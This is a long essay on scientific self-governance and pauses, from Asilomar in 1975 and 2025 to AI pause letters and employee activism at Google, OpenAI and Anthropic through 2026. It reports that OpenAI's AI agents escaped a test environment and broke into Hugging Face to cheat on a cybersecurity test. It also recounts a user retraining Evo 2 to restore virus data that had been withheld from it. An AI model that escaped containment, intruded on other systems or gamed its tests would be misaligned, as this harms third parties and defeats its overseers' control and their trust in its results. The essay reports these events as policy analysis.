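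J. Benjamin Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (Science, 2025) argues that Asilomar's lasting legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves. It says this model may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has ended in distrust. The claim is hard to test over fifty years, since people have had many other reasons to distrust biotechnology, but distrust appeared quickly. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes newspapers full of scare headlines after the conference, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Fights followed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and other cities. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 after biologists lobbied him, and Kennedy's bill for a national commission died in the House of Representatives, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar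 Moment"* (2015).

Defenders reply that this narrowness made an agreement possible. Berg later said that the technology may owe much of its success to scientists' early caution, and shared rules did let the research go ahead. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told Michigan Public that very few people did such work in 1975, so it made sense to bring the experts together. He no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide how science moves forward. That seems fair, since the scientists were the right people to rate the hazards of *E. coli*, but their success at this did not entitle them to decide everything else.

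### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for a conference that took earlier criticism seriously. The organisers invited social scientists, artists, Indigenous groups and many young researchers, and divided the discussion into five themes, including biological weapons and AI in biotechnology. Even so, GMWatch reported in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) that an open statement had challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy.

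The participants reached no common position. They produced 27 documents called "entreaties", each of which needed the backing of only 10% of attendees, or about 30 people. Two dealt with the use of genetic engineering in conservation, and both only set out the arguments on each side. Cobb, who took part, noticed that the editing of human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous hardly came up. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains the contrast with 1975, when scientists made a promise about their own conduct that the NIH could turn into a rule. Those who signed an entreaty asked other people to act and made no commitment of their own that a regulator could adopt.

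Another difference is that nobody had stopped work before the 2025 meeting. The biologists of 1975 had to reach some agreement to resume their experiments, whereas the participants in 2025 could continue their work without one.

The AI sessions included an example of failed containment. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had added them back and posted the altered model online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The omission was meant to work like a weakened strain of *E. coli*, but users can retrain a model once they have downloaded it.

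### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also chose Asilomar for its January 2017 conference of AI researchers and company leaders. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference arrived at a set of principles. The institute's staff collected opinions from published reports, condensed them into a list and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the list, sometimes producing several versions of one principle. The organisers then held a final survey and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

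The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover research funding, privacy, human control and much else. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Another would place AI systems that improve or copy themselves under "strict safety and control measures", without specifying the measures or who would apply them. No principle required anyone to stop an experiment, and no committee or funder was in place to turn the list into rules. Some signatories had doubts. Dan Weld of the University of Washington supported the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities, but worried that it would distract people from more immediate problems such as job losses.

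This vagueness was possible because the AI researchers, unlike the biologists in 1975, had not paused their work and did not need to agree on terms for resuming it. They could endorse general aims without settling what any of them would have to give up. The 90% threshold let a small minority block a principle, but a specific restriction could still have passed. The 1975 statement ruled out particular experiments and would have met the same threshold, since only four or five people voted against it.

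### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute called for an actual halt on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the institute lists 31,810 signatures.

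Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group, thought that only governments could enforce a pause and that they should not halt technologies they did not understand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

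No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not say it was complying with the letter. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July, and within a year of the letter Google and Anthropic had released models that rivaled GPT-4. The letter made it more respectable to discuss a halt, though ChatGPT's success had already caused public alarm about AI.

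As in 1974, only a few organisations could do the work that the signatories wanted paused. But most of the signatories did not work for those organisations, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The request was also harder to apply than Berg's. "More powerful" could refer to computing power or to performance on some test, and OpenAI had not published how much computing it had used to train GPT-4. The signatories did not name a meeting or an official body that could end the pause.

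In October 2025 the institute published a shorter and broader demand. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI that would surpass people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could do this safely and controllably. More than 106,000 people have signed, from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Requiring public buy-in gives the public a part in the decision, which Asilomar did not do. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, and most signatories were not building superintelligence, so they gave up little by signing.

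### The revival of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 some AI company leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown. That October, two American public radio reports drew on the 1970s for guidance, Nick Fountain's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026) and, a day later, KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026). Fountain's report treats the slowdown as a collective action problem, in which no company wants to slow down unless all of them do. AI employees had made much the same point in *Pacing the Frontier*. Berg's colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, because a biologist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, while AI companies have to answer to investors and have enormous revenues at stake.

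On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Their proposal is closer to Berg's letter than anything the Future of Life Institute has published, because the people making it control the work. It also outlines how work could resume. But Berg's committee stopped its own work before asking others to join, while OpenAI's leaders offered to accept limits that the companies had not yet agreed on.

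Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction. The biologists' first scale was also crude, but visitors could check whether a laboratory had an airlock, and few biologists stood to get rich by evading the rules.

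Under OpenAI's proposal, the companies would still choose the limits. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argued in the magazine Noema in September 2026 that a citizens' assembly should set the pace of AI instead. Such an assembly consists of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate before deciding. Her proposal addresses the complaint that Science for the People made in 1975, and something like it has worked on a small scale. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. City officials chose the panel's members rather than drawing lots, and none of the members did such research. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law in 1977.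 The council could regulate the laboratories because they were in its city. An assembly on AI would need a government, and probably several, willing to impose its decision on the companies.

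## How employees press their companies: from Project Maven to the letters of 2026

Employees can press a company without any official's help because it needs their work. They can refuse a task, resign, or embarrass the company in front of customers and recruits, and managers then have to decide whether a disputed project is worth the trouble. Google's staff tried all three in 2018.

### Project Maven

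The Pentagon was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Under Project Maven, Google supplied AI that searched thousands of hours of footage and flagged images for people to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don't want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). Global News reported that Google said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Many employees thought it could still help the military kill people.

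Few employees knew of the contract until some discussed it on an internal mailing list in early 2018. The technology site Gizmodo made the contract public in March. By early April about 3,100 employees had signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology.

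Some Google employees went further and resigned. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported the departures in May, and the philosopher Peter Asaro, who was gathering support from outside academics, put the number at more than a dozen. Bloomberg later reported that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military work.

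On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Google published its AI principles. It pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications.

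The people who resigned were a tiny part of Google's workforce of about 85,000, and even the signatories made up less than 4%. Google could have replaced them, but it probably cared more about its reputation among the researchers it wanted to hire. Maven was also cheap to give up. Greene had put its value at $9 million, though leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow much larger.

That August, staff learned of Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and had to write another letter. Belfield quotes two of the organisers, who called policing a company one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff.

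Palantir, a data analysis company willing to do military work, took over much of Maven, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on the company's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, whose remark about the power of individual researchers opens Belfield's paper, and another executive explained the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

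Google had also become harsher with protesters. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted work. Occupying an office is a more serious breach than signing a letter, so the two cases aren't directly comparable. But when about 200 Google DeepMind employees only signed a letter that May asking the company to drop its military contracts, Google kept the contracts.

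### When another company takes the work

The Maven protesters expected the argument that another company would do the work if Google didn't. They replied that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google" (Common Dreams, 2018). That is a good answer for someone worried about Google's reputation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep the technology from the Pentagon.

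An example with invented numbers shows how hard the second aim is. Suppose four companies could supply a military AI system, and staff at each have a 50% chance of blocking the contract. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company refuses is about 94%, but the chance that all four refuse is only ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. So the Pentagon would nearly always get its system, even though activists would nearly always win at one or more companies.

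Even if stronger protests gave staff an 80% chance of winning at each of the four companies, all four would refuse only 41% of the time, assuming they decided independently. If the chance at each company stayed at 50% but all four always made the same decision, they would all refuse half the time. But they would also all agree half the time, compared with 6% if they decided independently.

Employees organize letters across companies because a manager who expects a rival to take a contract has little reason to turn it down. If the rival's staff are visibly resisting too, refusing looks less damaging, and each company becomes more likely to refuse when the others do.

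### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Google and OpenAI employees pressed for limits on military AI in February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time.

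Google and OpenAI staff published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* quotes their complaint that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that they wanted their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. More than 200 people had signed by 27 February. A day later, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, and the total eventually reached nearly 900. More than 100 Google AI staff also wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder.

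At first the letter seemed to be working. Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). But he was already negotiating his own deal, which he announced within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, according to Hvylya's account of The Atlantic's reporting. Altman said that the agreement respected both limits. If its terms bind the Pentagon, the letter's signatories got much of what they wanted, but if they don't, OpenAI did what the signatories had feared one of the companies would do.

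The letter's signatories expressed a hope and did not threaten to stop work, so Altman could disappoint them with little immediate consequence. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. When Anthropic took its dispute with the government to court, employees of rival companies filed a brief in its support, according to Fortune (2026). Competitors' employees rarely show such solidarity, but they filed the brief after the Pentagon had found another supplier.

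### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest letter of 2026 was directed at the US government instead. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support an international effort to create technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

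The signatories wanted the means to arrange a pause later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This was a much smaller request than the one in the 2023 pause letter, and it attracted people who had not signed that letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

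A copy of the list from launch day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by that evening.

| Company | Signatures | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

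These shares are rough. The staff totals include salespeople and recruiters, so support among researchers was probably higher. Google's share is, if anything, too high, because some signatories worked outside DeepMind and Google employs many times 10,219 people.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories were advising Washington with their employers' support, much as the nuclear scientists had tried to do, rather than bargaining with those employers. Their influence depended on officials believing that they knew what was about to happen inside the laboratories. They had a better claim to be believed on this than the Maven protesters had on the ethics of war. But because OpenAI had helped with the wording,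 officials could wonder how much of the statement was independent expert opinion and how much was a corporate position.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement far too soft. He objected to its opening, where the signatories write that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, nobody would accept a statement that began with better commutes. He also thought the terms "security measures" and "oversight" made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

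Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but defended the signatories' choice, arguing that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He is probably right, but a statement that an AI company's chief executive can sign is unlikely to require much of the company. This one contains no request for companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, though John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a personal comment that he would like them to do so before the government became involved.

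One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that it would achieve much, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management. The reader cited OpenAI in November 2023, after the board had dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Nearly everyone had signed, they had little to lose by leaving, and the company could not have survived without them. No AI protest about safety or weapons has come close to those conditions. The OpenAI employees were also opposing a board whose job was to restrain the chief executive they wanted back.

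Some politicians did respond in 2026. A week after the statement's launch, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In late September the leading American companies signed a voluntary accord on safeguards with President Trump. They promised to regulate themselves, which fell well short of the international effort their employees had requested.

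### Resignation and dismissal in the autumn of 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

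Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Giving up that money made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Anthropic could manage without one researcher, but it had more to fear from colleagues who agreed with him in public and stayed. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit had made it easier for others to use their voice. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

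By October researchers seemed to be changing company policy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI had also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

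OpenAI said its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Other sources told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and now wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. All three accounts fit the timing, since the protests, the backlash and the Hugging Face break-in came within a few months of one another. The cancelled donation is the best evidence of the researchers' influence, because they had objected to that particular group. OpenAI's support for the bills is weaker evidence, because a company that expected regulation might have backed them without pressure from staff.

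The day before Curi's report appeared, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. The company told AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

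Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He said managers told him they were firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access for recruiting, and said she had asked the IT department to remove it.

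OpenAI denied any retaliation and said that each of the three had broken its rules more than once. The company does not fire people for raising concerns, according to an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The firings may discourage other staff from speaking in either case. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and employees who cannot tell which conversation with an outside evaluator might end their careers have good reason to avoid all such conversations.

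### What the law protects

Employees had already protested against confidentiality agreements in 2024. That May it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had earned. It dropped the practice after a public outcry. In June thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies to protect staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

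They needed such promises because ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap by protecting some employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It does not protect a researcher who takes the same concern to a journalist or to an evaluator such as METR.

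### Are researchers still scarce?

Belfield expected AI workers to keep their influence for as long as companies struggled to replace them. Companies still struggle to replace the top researchers. Curi reports that competition for them drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people. Companies may also need these researchers' consent for any deal they strike with the government or with one another, which would make the researchers the kind of veto player that Belfield described.

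Few employees are in that position. OpenAI now has more than 10,000 staff, and it evidently thought it could do without three members of its safety teams during a safety crisis. The elite researchers also have the most to lose if a slowdown reduces the value of their shares.

AI itself may be a greater threat to employees' bargaining power. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work, so it does not show that Anthropic could have dismissed a quarter of its researchers. Still, a small crew with thousands of AI agents might be able to do the research that Belfield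 assumed a skeleton crew could not.

For a while, automation could instead increase employees' leverage. If one researcher directs work that used to occupy ten, her resignation hurts the company more. Her advantage lasts only until AI or enough other people can direct the work too. Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to use it now. The physicists of the Manhattan Project lost theirs as the bomb neared completion.

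Many employees seem to feel that time is short. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026), based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

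One option under debate is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that this "doesn't make it safe", and it could also weaken the employees who favour it. An unreleased model can still write code and run experiments for its developer, so employees who blocked its release might be easier to replace in their next dispute.
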